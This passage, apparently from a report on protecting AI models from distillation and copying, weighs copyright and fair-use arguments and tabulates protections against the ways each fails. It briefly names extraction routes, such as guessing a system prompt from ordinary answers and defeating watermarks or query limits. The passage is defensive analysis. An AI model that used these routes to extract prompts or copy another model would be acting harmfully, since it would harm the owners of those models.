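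Copyright offers less protection. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft at all if nobody can hold copyright in an AI's output. If the company has no copyright in the letters its model writes, it has no copyright claim against the hospital for copying them to train another model. It would have to rely on the contract or on trade-secret law.

*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) describes a brief that the US Department of Justice filed on 1 September 2026 in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. The department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, which doesn't require the copyright holder's permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative." About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. Klaassen argues that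 the US government can't consistently hold both positions.

Legally, perhaps it can. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to fraud or breach of contract, and the agencies' complaint rests largely on fake or shared accounts and breached terms. But the department's brief would still help a copier sued for copyright infringement, because if training on a newspaper's articles is transformative, training on a chatbot's answers may be too. The brief is only an argument, so it doesn't bind the judge.

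### Matching protections to assets

In the table, "behaviour" means the answers that a copy learns to imitate.

| Protection | Assets it helps protect | Access it applies to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or rounding scores | Last layer, adapter structure, some behaviour | Hosted service | Training on text or labels |
| Removing logit bias | Last layer | Hosted service that returns some scores | Joint training that reveals full logits |
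| Query limits | Last layer, broad behaviour | Hosted service, joint training | Narrow tasks that need few queries |
| Monitoring | Behaviour, adapter, system prompt | Hosted service, and joint training if the company can read the inputs | A hospital that learns from its normal traffic |
| Antidistillation | Behaviour, mainly reasoning | Text | Further training; answers that must be exact |
| Prompt filters and instructions | System prompt | Text | Guessing the prompt from ordinary answers |
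| Watermarks | Behaviour, reused prompts | Text | Codes, private copies, weakened signals |
| Fingerprints | Base weights, adapter | Scores or weights from the suspect | Copies built on another base model |
| Training on secret shares | Adapter | Joint training | The finished service's answers |
| Emulator | Withheld or compressed layers | Model sent out for training | Layers sent unchanged |
| Trusted hardware | Base weights, adapter, prompts | Model on the hospital's machines | Hardware breaks, training on answers |
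| Contract | All assets | Every level | Intruders, breaches that nobody discovers |
| Trade-secret law | Base weights, adapter, well-guarded prompts | Every level, including theft by intruders | Lawful reverse engineering |
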